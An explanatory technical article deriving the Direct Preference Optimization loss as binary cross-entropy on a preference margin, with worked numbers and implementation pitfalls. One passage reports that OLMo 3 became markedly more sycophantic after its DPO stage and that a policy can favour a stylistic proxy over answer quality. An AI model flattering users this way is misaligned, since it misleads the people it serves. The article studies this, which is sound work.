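# The DPO loss as binary cross-entropy on the preference margin

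## Preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and cross-entropy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, with a frozen earlier copy of the model as the baseline. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which statisticians have long used to fit logistic regression. The language model acts as a classifier that predicts which of the two responses an annotator preferred.

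In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate model to score responses and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model toward high scores. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and matched or beat it at summarization and single-turn dialogue. The paper came out in May 2023, but according to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training, practitioners needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that finding the settings was mostly a matter of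 using surprisingly low learning rates. The first popular model to result was Zephyr-β, in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B followed.

In 2026 DPO is usually one of several stages in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The order varies. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports a short DPO run before reinforcement learning, while the recipe in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) ends with a short DPO run on only about 1,000 pairs.

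### What a preference record contains

A preference record is a triplet (x, y_w, y_l) of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example adapted from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. The prompt is a question about whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen response says that it can help and warns about the smell. The rejected response says that garlic may be one of the best natural antibiotics and would probably work.

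A preference triplet records which response the annotator preferred but not how strongly, so an obvious choice and a nearly random one produce the same triplet.

Annotators can produce such records by comparing two responses directly, but other methods take less work per pair. Ranking four responses to a prompt gives six pairs, one for every combination, and picking only the best of the four gives three. Lambert notes that most of the popular datasets today use a strong language model, rather than a person, to judge the outputs of other models.

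Sometimes nobody compares the two responses. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers took the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model of the same family, assuming that the larger model writes the better answer. The label then records which model wrote each response, so "the annotator preferred y_w" is shorthand for whatever process produced the label. That process affects what a model learns. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after its DPO stage as before, and that training on these pairs alone gave a higher rate than training on GPT-judged pairs.

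### The log-probability of a response

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the log-probability is the corresponding sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

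Here π is the model, T the number of tokens in the response and y_{<t} the tokens before position t. Take a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their product is 0.02, and its logarithm (natural, like all logarithms here) is −3.91. Real responses are far longer. A response of 300 tokens at 0.4 each would have a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁹, which is too small for the number formats that training software uses, but its log-probability is −275, which is easy to handle. To calculate this, the software feeds an existing response through the model and reads off the probability of each token, without generating any text.

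DPO does this with two models. The *policy*, π_θ, is the language model being trained, with parameters θ. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen model whose probabilities DPO compares with the policy's. Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference and start the policy from the same weights, so the two assign identical probabilities at the first training step. When the model that generated the preference data is unavailable, they make a substitute reference by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

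### Scores, log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model

A classifier usually computes some unbounded score first and converts it into a probability afterwards. The standard conversion for two classes is the sigmoid, or logistic function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid σ maps a score of 0 to a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 to 0.88, and a score of −2 to 0.12. The last two probabilities add up to 1 because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z) for any score z, so flipping the sign of the score swaps the probabilities of the two classes.

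The inverse of the sigmoid takes a probability p back to its score:

$$\sigma^{-1}(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, so the score is the *log-odds*. A probability of 0.75 means odds of three to one and log-odds of 1.10. Machine-learning texts also call the log-odds the *logit*.

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons that fits this machinery exactly (Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s, for tournaments). Each competitor has a score, and the scores alone determine the chance that one beats another. For two responses to a prompt, with r(x, y) as the score of response y, the probability that the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

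$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The middle expression is a softmax over two scores, the exponential of the first score divided by the sum of both exponentials. Dividing its numerator and denominator by the exponential of the first score gives the sigmoid on the right. The difference between the two scores is therefore the log-odds that the annotator prefers the first response. If the first response scores 1.5 and the second 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and the annotator prefers the first with probability 0.75.

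Elo chess ratings use the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has expected odds of ten to one, or a probability of 0.91, whether their ratings are 1400 and 1000 or 2800 and 2400.

Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the preference probability, so the absolute level of the scores for a prompt cannot be recovered from comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two scoring functions imply the same preference probabilities if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. This is a nuisance for anyone who wants to know how good a response is in absolute terms, but DPO relies on it. The one quantity in DPO's derivation that is impractical to compute depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry model is still an assumption about annotators,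 and some patterns of preference, such as cycles, fit no set of scores.

### Cross-entropy over two outcomes and over a vocabulary

Suppose a classifier gives probability p to an outcome, and let the label t be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The *binary cross-entropy* is

$$L(t, p) = -\big[\,t \log p + (1 - t)\log(1 - p)\,\big]$$

One of the two terms in the cross-entropy loss is always zero, so the loss is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review that a classifier rates as positive with probability 0.70. If the review is positive, the loss is −log 0.70 ≈ 0.36. If it is negative, the loss is −log 0.30 ≈ 1.2. A classifier that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every example. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, and grows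 without limit as that probability approaches 0.

The formula comes from maximum likelihood. A classifier that outputs p gives probability pᵗ(1 − p)¹⁻ᵗ to the label t, and the negative log of that probability is the expression above. Minimizing the average loss over a dataset therefore means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable.

Ordinary language-model training also uses a cross-entropy loss, but its classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the correct class at each position is the next token in the training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token response amounts to 200 classification problems with 50,000 classes each. Supervised fine-tuning on a chosen response minimizes the sum of the losses on these problems, which equals −log π_θ(y_w | x), and does not use the rejected response.

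A preference pair, by contrast, is a single classification problem with two classes, however long the responses are. Token probabilities affect the loss only through the log-probabilities of the two responses, each of which is a sum over tokens. The DPO loss and the fine-tuning loss also have different scales. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens gives a loss of log 50,000, or about 10.8 per token, while a uniform guess between two responses gives 0.69. Comparing a DPO loss of 0.6 with a fine-tuning loss of 1.5 therefore doesn't show which stage went better.

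### From reward models to the DPO loss

Classifying pairs in this way was standard practice before DPO, in the first half of RLHF. Developers sample two responses to a prompt from the fine-tuned model and have someone choose between them. They then train a *reward model* r_φ, with parameters φ, to give each response a score. The reward model is typically a language model with one extra linear layer, which maps the internal representation at the last token to a single number. Rafailov and colleagues frame its training as binary classification and write the loss as

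$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where the expectation is an average over the preference dataset D. This is binary cross-entropy with the Bradley-Terry probability as p. The label has disappeared from the formula because the dataset always lists the chosen response first, which makes t equal to 1 for every pair. With scores of 1.5 and 0.4 for the chosen and rejected response, the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.29; with the scores the other way round it is 1.39.

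The Bradley-Terry probability has no intercept, a constant that shifts every prediction the same way. Ordinary logistic regression has one, so it could lower its loss by always predicting that the first response is preferred. Under Bradley-Terry, swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score difference and turns 0.75 into 0.25, so the reward model can lower its loss only by scoring the responses differently.

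Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the change from ordinary training as replacing the cross-entropy loss with a pairwise comparison loss. This is accurate if "cross-entropy" means token-level cross-entropy, because the pairwise loss is also a cross-entropy.

In the second half of RLHF, the reward model scores single responses, and the policy learns to write responses that score well. The objective is the average reward of the policy's responses minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a positive constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward text that the reward model scores unreliably because it is unlike anything in the training data,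 or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Because the policy samples discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate this objective, so they use reinforcement learning. Xiao and Zhu's version uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward.

DPO starts from the same objective and needs only the policy and the reference model. For any given reward, a formula exists for the policy that maximizes the objective, and Rafailov and colleagues solve that formula for the reward. In the pairwise loss, β times the log-ratio of a response (the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's) can then stand in for the reward model's score. With each log-ratio written out as a difference of two log-probabilities, the DPO loss is

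$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss differs from the reward-model loss only in the expression inside the large parentheses after σ. Fitting the classifier now adjusts the language model itself, so training leaves no separate reward model to optimize against.

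The expression in the large parentheses is the *preference margin*, m, a single number computed for each pair from four log-probabilities and β. The sigmoid turns m into a probability, and the negative logarithm turns that probability into a loss, whose slope determines how strongly each pair moves the policy. The average over D raises the harder question of which probabilities the classifier is estimating when annotators disagree or the Bradley-Terry model does not hold. The outer function, −log σ, can be replaced when labels are wrong or lopsided. Because m is available for every pair at every step, practitioners track its average and the share of pairs in which it is positive, along with the loss, during training.

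## Computing the preference margin of a pair

### From the RLHF objective to an implicit reward

The formula for the preference margin comes from solving the RLHF objective exactly. For one prompt x and some reward r, the best policy is the π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The average of the second term is β times the KL divergence, so this is the reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Because r/β equals log exp(r/β), it can move inside the logarithm, where the denominator becomes π_ref · exp(r/β). That product is positive for every response but does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum makes it one:

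$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With π* in the denominator, the quantity to minimize is the KL divergence from π to π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the KL divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

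This solution was known before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the opposite direction, to express the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. An artificial case with three possible responses and β = 1 shows how it relates to the original reward:

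| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The fourth column sums to Z(x) = 2.15, and log Z(x) = 0.77. Each log-ratio is lower than its reward by this amount, so the log-ratios have the same gaps of 1 as the rewards.

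### Why Z(x) cancels

In the table, Z(x) is a sum of three terms. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, and computing Z(x) requires the reward of each one, as well as the rewards of all responses of other lengths. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

The Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same number in both rewards and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

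$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side involves only log-probabilities of the two responses in the dataset, which take little compute to calculate. Replacing the unknown π* with the policy π_θ gives the preference margin m.

This substitution is valid at every point in training. If we use a policy's implicit reward as the reward, Z(x) is the sum of the policy's own probabilities, which is 1, and the formula for the optimum returns the same policy. Every policy is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward, so no second optimization is needed after fitting the implicit reward to the preference data.

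Dropping Z(x) also does not restrict what DPO can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by a prompt-dependent amount have the same optimal policy. They also prove that, if the reference model gives every response a positive probability, exactly one reward in each family of such rewards has the form of an implicit reward. The last column of the table gives this reward.

The cancellation depends on both responses sharing a prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the reward as the scaled log-ratio plus an offset for the prompt, which the implicit reward omits. Two prompts generally have different offsets, so an implicit reward of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.3 on another does not mean that the first response is better.

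### The margin of an example pair

The calculation for one pair has four steps:

1. Run the prompt and the chosen response through the policy and add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Do the same for the rejected response.
2. Obtain the same two sums from the reference model.
3. For each response, subtract the reference model's sum from the policy's. This gives two log-ratios.
4. Subtract the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen one's, and multiply by β.

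Suppose that partway through training a pair has these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | −55 | −57 | +2 |
| Reference model | −60 | −50 | −10 |
| Policy minus reference | +5 | −7 | 12 |

The log-ratios are +5 for the chosen response and −7 for the rejected one. The chosen response is about 148 times (e⁵) as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the rejected response is about 1/1,100 (e⁻⁷) as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 12, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives a preference margin of 1.2.

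Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1, which is also the default in the *DPO Trainer* of Hugging Face's TRL library. For summarization they used 0.5, which would turn the same four log-probabilities into a margin of 6. Margins from runs with different β are comparable only after each is divided by its β.

Only the policy's two log-probabilities change during training, so the software can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them, and remove that model from memory. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, this halves peak memory use. Hugging Face's trainer supports it but leaves it off by default.

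### Grouping by response and grouping by model

The 12 in the corner of the table is the difference between the two entries to its left, and also the difference between the two entries above it. With the factor β included, these are two ways of writing the same margin:

$$m = \underbrace{0.1 \times 5}_{\text{chosen}} - \underbrace{0.1 \times (-7)}_{\text{rejected}} = 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2$$

$$m = 0.1 \times \big[\underbrace{(-55 + 57)}_{\text{policy}} - \underbrace{(-60 + 50)}_{\text{reference}}\big] = 0.1 \times [\,2 + 10\,] = 1.2$$

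The first line is the difference between the implicit rewards, 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.7 for the rejected one, so it shows how each response's probability changed. Log-ratios of −3 and −15 would also differ by 12, but both responses would then be less probable than under the reference model.

The second line is a difference of log-odds. Given that a model produced one of these two responses, the odds that it produced the chosen one are π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x), and the last column of the table gives the logarithm of those odds. The odds are about 7.4 to 1 under the policy and about 1 to 22,000 under the reference model. The margin is β times the change in log-odds from the reference model to the policy.

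Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, write the margin in the second form and interpret a positive value as a sign that the policy distinguishes the preference better than the base model does. A policy can improve on a pair in this sense and still give the rejected response the higher probability.

The blog post *Continued musing on DPO* treats the reference model's log-odds as a threshold that differs from pair to pair, and objects to how DPO sets it. Squaring all the reference model's probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 preserves its ranking of every pair of responses but doubles its log-odds, from −10 to −20 in the example. The margin then rises from 1.2 to 2.2, although neither the policy nor the data changed. The post therefore gives the reference model's log-odds a separate coefficient γ, whereas DPO multiplies both the policy's and the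 reference model's log-odds by β. With γ = 0.05 the example's margin would be 0.7, and with γ = 0, which removes the reference model, it would be 0.2.

The published code of Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert's shorter version both group the terms by model to compute the loss and by response to compute the logged rewards. The variable names can mislead. In both programs, `pi_logratios` is the policy's log-odds between the two responses (+2 in the example), not the log-ratio of a response's policy probability to its reference probability. Lambert's `logits` is the log-ratio difference, 12, before multiplication by β.

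### Why the margin starts at zero

The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero at the first step, whatever the value of β. In the example, both models would start with log-probabilities of −60 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one. Both would have log-odds of −10, so the margin would be zero even though the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability.

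Hugging Face's trainer uses the initial policy as the reference unless the user supplies another model. It also turns off dropout in both models by default. Dropout randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero during training, so two copies of the same model would give slightly different log-probabilities with dropout on. These differences could add up over hundreds of tokens.

A first margin clearly different from zero suggests that the two models are not identical or that some randomness makes their outputs differ. A first margin of zero is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because code that counts the wrong tokens makes the same error for both models, and the errors cancel until training changes the policy.

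Some runs update the reference model during training. Hugging Face's trainer has an optional setting that periodically mixes the policy's current weights into the reference model, by default every 512 steps with a weight of 0.6 on the policy. This brings the two models closer together, so margins can drop suddenly even though the policy has not changed at that moment.

### Prompt tokens, padding and truncation

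A model's output at each position predicts the next token. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.sequence_processing* drops the first token from the targets and the last position from the model's outputs, so that each prediction lines up with the token it predicts. It then uses a mask to set the log-probabilities of unwanted tokens to zero and adds up the rest.

The mask normally excludes the prompt, but including it by mistake doesn't change a summed margin. The log-probability of prompt and response together is log π(x) + log π(y | x), and log π(x) is the same for both responses. Suppose the example's prompt has a log-probability of −30 under the policy and −32 under the reference model. Including it adds 2 to both log-ratios, which become +7 and −5, and their difference is still 12. The implicit rewards change from 0.5 and −0.7 to 0.7 and −0.5, so plots of the separate rewards would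 be wrong, although the margin and loss would still be correct. For the same reason, any words that both responses open with contribute nothing to the margin.

Software processes sequences in batches and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens until they match the longest. These tokens do not cancel in the margin, so counting them would introduce an error. Suppose the chosen response in the example has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 100, so the chosen one receives 50 padding tokens. If the code counts them, and the policy's log-probability is 0.05 lower than the reference model's on each, the chosen log-ratio falls from 5 to 2.5 and the margin from 1.2 to 0.95. The error would also depend on which other sequences were in the batch.

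The end-of-sequence token is part of the response, and Khorasani and colleagues include it in their token counts when the model scores it. But if a tokenizer has no padding token, Hugging Face's trainer uses the end-of-sequence token as padding. A mask that identified padding by its token would then also remove the one that ends the response, and the margin would no longer account for the probability of ending the response there. PyTorch's code avoids this problem by checking for a reserved value in the list of targets instead of a particular token.

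Truncation removes tokens that should count toward the margin. By default, Hugging Face keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and response combined. After a 900-token prompt, only the first 124 tokens of each response affect the margin. If the responses differ only after that point, the margin is zero throughout training. The same is true of any pair whose prompt is longer than the limit.

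The trainer also has a deprecated setting that cuts long sequences from the beginning. In a long pair, this removes more of the prompt from the sequence with the longer response. The two responses then have different prompts x, so cancelling Z(x) is no longer justified.

### Summed and length-averaged log-probabilities

The derivation calls for the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. PyTorch's function returns the sum by default and the average per token as an option. Averaging changes the margin to

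$$m_{\text{avg}} = \beta \left[ \frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right]$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. With 50 and 100 tokens, the example's log-ratios of +5 and −7 become +0.10 and −0.07 per token. Their difference is 0.17, and at β = 0.1 the margin is only 0.017. Averaging therefore needs a much larger β. *Limite 1B* uses β = 5 with averaged log-ratios, which would give 0.85 here. A β copied from a summed recipe into an averaged one, or the other way round, changes the margin by a factor of roughly the response length.

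People average the log-ratios over tokens because the summed margin depends on response length. Suppose the policy has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02, in a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100. The summed log-ratios are 6 and 2, so with β = 0.1 the summed margin is 0.4, even though every token changed by the same amount. The averaged margin is zero. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes the problem as an implicit reward that tends to grow with response length. But length also magnifies decreases. If the policy had lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.02, the summed margin would be −0.4 and the longer response would be at a disadvantage.

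This differs from the length problem in *SimPO* (2024), which proposes a method without a reference model. If the reward is just the policy's log-probability summed over tokens, a longer response usually has a lower reward because it has more tokens. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes this effect at the start of training, when a response of 500 tokens and one of 5 both have a log-ratio of zero. *SimPO* uses the average log-probability per token as its reward, and reports that training without the averaging produced longer but worse text.

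Length distorts the implicit reward more on some responses than on others. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on responses like those in the training data. But on text the trained policies generated, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. So a developer who checks for length bias only on held-out preference pairs could easily miss it.

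Instead of averaging the token log-ratios, *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) down-samples them before summing. Hugging Face's trainer offers another alternative, a setting between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. At 1 the setting has no effect, and at 0 those tokens are ignored.

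Averaging also breaks the derivation. Dividing each reward by the length of its response divides its β log Z(x) term too, so the two terms cancel only if the lengths are equal. The averaged loss omits them anyway. It still trains a classifier on pairs, but the classifier's score is no longer the reward difference that the RLHF objective implies.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models* attributes shorter responses and more stable training to the averaged loss. Khorasani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with averaged log-ratios, and a reward model preferred its answers to those of ordinary DPO on 65 to 68% of test prompts. But their method also uses annotators' ratings of how strong each preference was and a learned scale for each prompt, so averaging may explain only part of the improvement. By contrast, *Token-weighted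 Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added length normalization to a variant of DPO that weights tokens unequally, and scores on two chat benchmarks fell significantly. The paper attributes the drop to the normalized objective rewarding a high average per token instead of a high total for the response. It also notes that normalization effectively lowers β, so the two versions are hard to compare unless β is tuned separately for each.

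## Turning the margin into a probability and a loss

The example pair has a preference margin of 1.2. The sigmoid turns this margin into a preference probability, and the negative logarithm of the probability is the loss:

$$\sigma(1.2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.2}} = \frac{1}{1.301} = 0.769, \qquad -\log 0.769 = 0.263$$

The model predicts that an annotator would pick the chosen response about 77% of the time. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the same four log-probabilities would give a margin of −1.2, a preference probability of 0.231 and a loss of 1.463.

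The 0.769 is the probability that the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one, not the probability that the policy generates it, which is e⁻⁵⁵, or about 10⁻²⁴. The preference probability depends on β. At β = 0.5, the example's margin would be 6, the preference probability 0.998 and the loss 0.002.

| Margin m | Log-ratio difference at β = 0.1 | Preference probability σ(m) | Loss −log σ(m) |
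| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | −50 | 0.007 | 5.007 |
| −2 | −20 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 0.769 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

At a margin of zero the loss is log 2 = 0.693, the value for any 50/50 guess between two outcomes. Margins normally start at zero, so this is also the loss on every pair at the first step, whatever the dataset. Dividing a loss by log 2 converts it to bits, so the loss is 1 bit at a margin of zero and 0.38 bits for the example.

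### Why this is binary cross-entropy

Rafailov and colleagues call their objective "a simple binary cross-entropy objective", and it equals binary cross-entropy once we undo the sorting of each pair into chosen and rejected. As written, their formula has a single logarithm and no label, while binary cross-entropy has two terms and a label t.

Take a preference pair and flip a coin to decide which response to list first. Call the responses y₁ and y₂ in their listed order, and let t be 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0 if the annotator preferred y₂. Let d be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂, so that σ(d) is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers y₁. The binary cross-entropy is

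$$L = -\big[\,t \log \sigma(d) + (1 - t) \log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\,\big]$$

If the coin puts the chosen response first, then t = 1 and d = m. The second term is zero, and the loss is −log σ(m).

If the coin puts the rejected response first, then t = 0 and d = −m. The first term is zero, and the loss is −log(1 − σ(−m)). Since 1 − σ(−m) = σ(m), the loss is again −log σ(m).

If we list the rejected response in the example first, d is −0.7 − 0.5 = −1.2 and σ(d) is 0.231. The correct label is then 0, to which the classifier assigns probability 0.769, so the loss is again 0.263. Since the order doesn't change the loss, we can always list the chosen response first. Averaging this loss over the dataset gives the DPO loss.

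Published versions of this argument differ mainly in notation. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, order the responses independently of the label, for instance by hashing their text, and use +1 and −1 as labels instead of 1 and 0. Multiplying d by the label Y flips the sign of d when the annotator preferred the second response, so a single term, −log σ(Yd), covers both cases. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same labels and describe DPO as binary logistic prediction from the prompt and the two unsorted responses.

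Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, start from a loss with one term for each possible label and show that it reduces to the sorted form for any function f of the reward difference, so sorting works for many losses besides cross-entropy. Cross-entropy belongs to this family because the sigmoid's symmetry makes the second term, −log(1 − σ(d)), equal to the first with the sign of d reversed.

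Long before DPO, *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked et al., 2005) applied this loss to score differences to train RankNet, a neural network for ranking search results. RankNet's loss keeps both cross-entropy terms because the label can be any probability from 0 to 1. A label of 0.5 marks a tie, and equal scores then minimize the loss. A sorted DPO record cannot express a tie, but this may not matter much, because adding ties to the training pairs in the paper's experiment on artificial data changed the test results by at most 0.002.

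The loss goes by several names. *DPO Unchained* (2025) calls −log p the "log-loss" when it is written as a function of the probability and the "logistic loss" when it is written as a function of the score. The names "negative log-sigmoid" and "binary cross-entropy with logits" come from software libraries.

### Why the classifier cannot always answer 1

Sorting gives every record the label 1. A spam filter trained only on spam would learn to call every message spam, so why does DPO not fail in the same way?

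The policy scores each response separately, with only the prompt as context, so its input doesn't show whether the response was chosen or rejected. The classifier can't output 1 every time, because that would require a positive margin for a pair in both orders, and swapping the responses flips the margin's sign, as it does with a reward model's score difference.

An intercept c added to the margin would break this symmetry. With c = 10, a pair whose responses have equal implicit rewards would have a loss of 0.00005 in the sorted order, and training could push the loss on the whole dataset toward zero by raising c, without learning anything about the responses. In random order, a large c would not help, because the same pair would have a loss of 10.00005 whenever the rejected response came first. Making all responses more probable does not have the same effect as adding an intercept, because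 equal changes to both log-ratios cancel.

The argument depends on the score being a difference. Tang and colleagues point out that a classifier of pairs could in general be any function of the two responses. One example is a language model that reads both responses in one prompt and names the better one. If developers trained it on records that always put the preferred response first, it could reach a loss near zero by always naming the first response, so they would have to shuffle the order. The same concern arises in evaluation. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses from different methods, they randomized the order each time.

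A policy can still lower its DPO loss by favoring any other property that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses across a dataset. In the OLMo 3 pairs that came from a large and a small Qwen model, for example, it could favor the large model's distinctive style, whether or not that style improves the answers.

### The loss as a negative log-likelihood

The DPO loss is a binary cross-entropy, so it is the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices. If these choices are independent given the prompts and responses, their joint probability is the product of the preference probabilities for each pair, so the total loss is the sum of the losses for each pair.

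Suppose a dataset has three pairs, with margins of 1.2, 2 and −2. Their preference probabilities are 0.769, 0.881 and 0.119, and the product is 0.081. The losses are 0.263, 0.127 and 2.127, and their sum is 2.517, which is the negative log of that product.

A simpler penalty would be 1 − p, where p is the preference probability. This is the chance of wrongly guessing the annotator's choice if the guess is random and picks the chosen response with probability p. Suppose one policy assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to the annotator's choices on two pairs, and another assigns 0.5 to both. The simpler penalty totals 1 for each policy. But the log loss totals 4.62 for the first and 1.39 for the second, because the joint probability of the observed choices is 0.0099 under the first and 0.25 under the second.

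The two penalties differ most when p is small. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.09 to 1 − p, and lowering it again to 0.001 adds only 0.009. Each step makes the observed dataset ten times less probable, so each adds 2.30 to the log loss.

The drawback of using the logarithm is that individual records can have a large effect on the loss. A pair with a margin of −5 contributes as much to the total as 19 pairs with a margin of 1.2. That is appropriate if the label is right and the policy is wrong, but harmful if an annotator clicked the wrong button. If the loss were 1 − p instead, no pair could contribute more than 1. Tang and colleagues mention a related bounded penalty from the classification literature, the Savage loss, which equals (1 − p)² and has proved robust to outliers. It is not convex, although their table lists it as such, because no bounded loss that varies with the margin can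 be convex. Bounding the loss therefore makes it harder to optimize.

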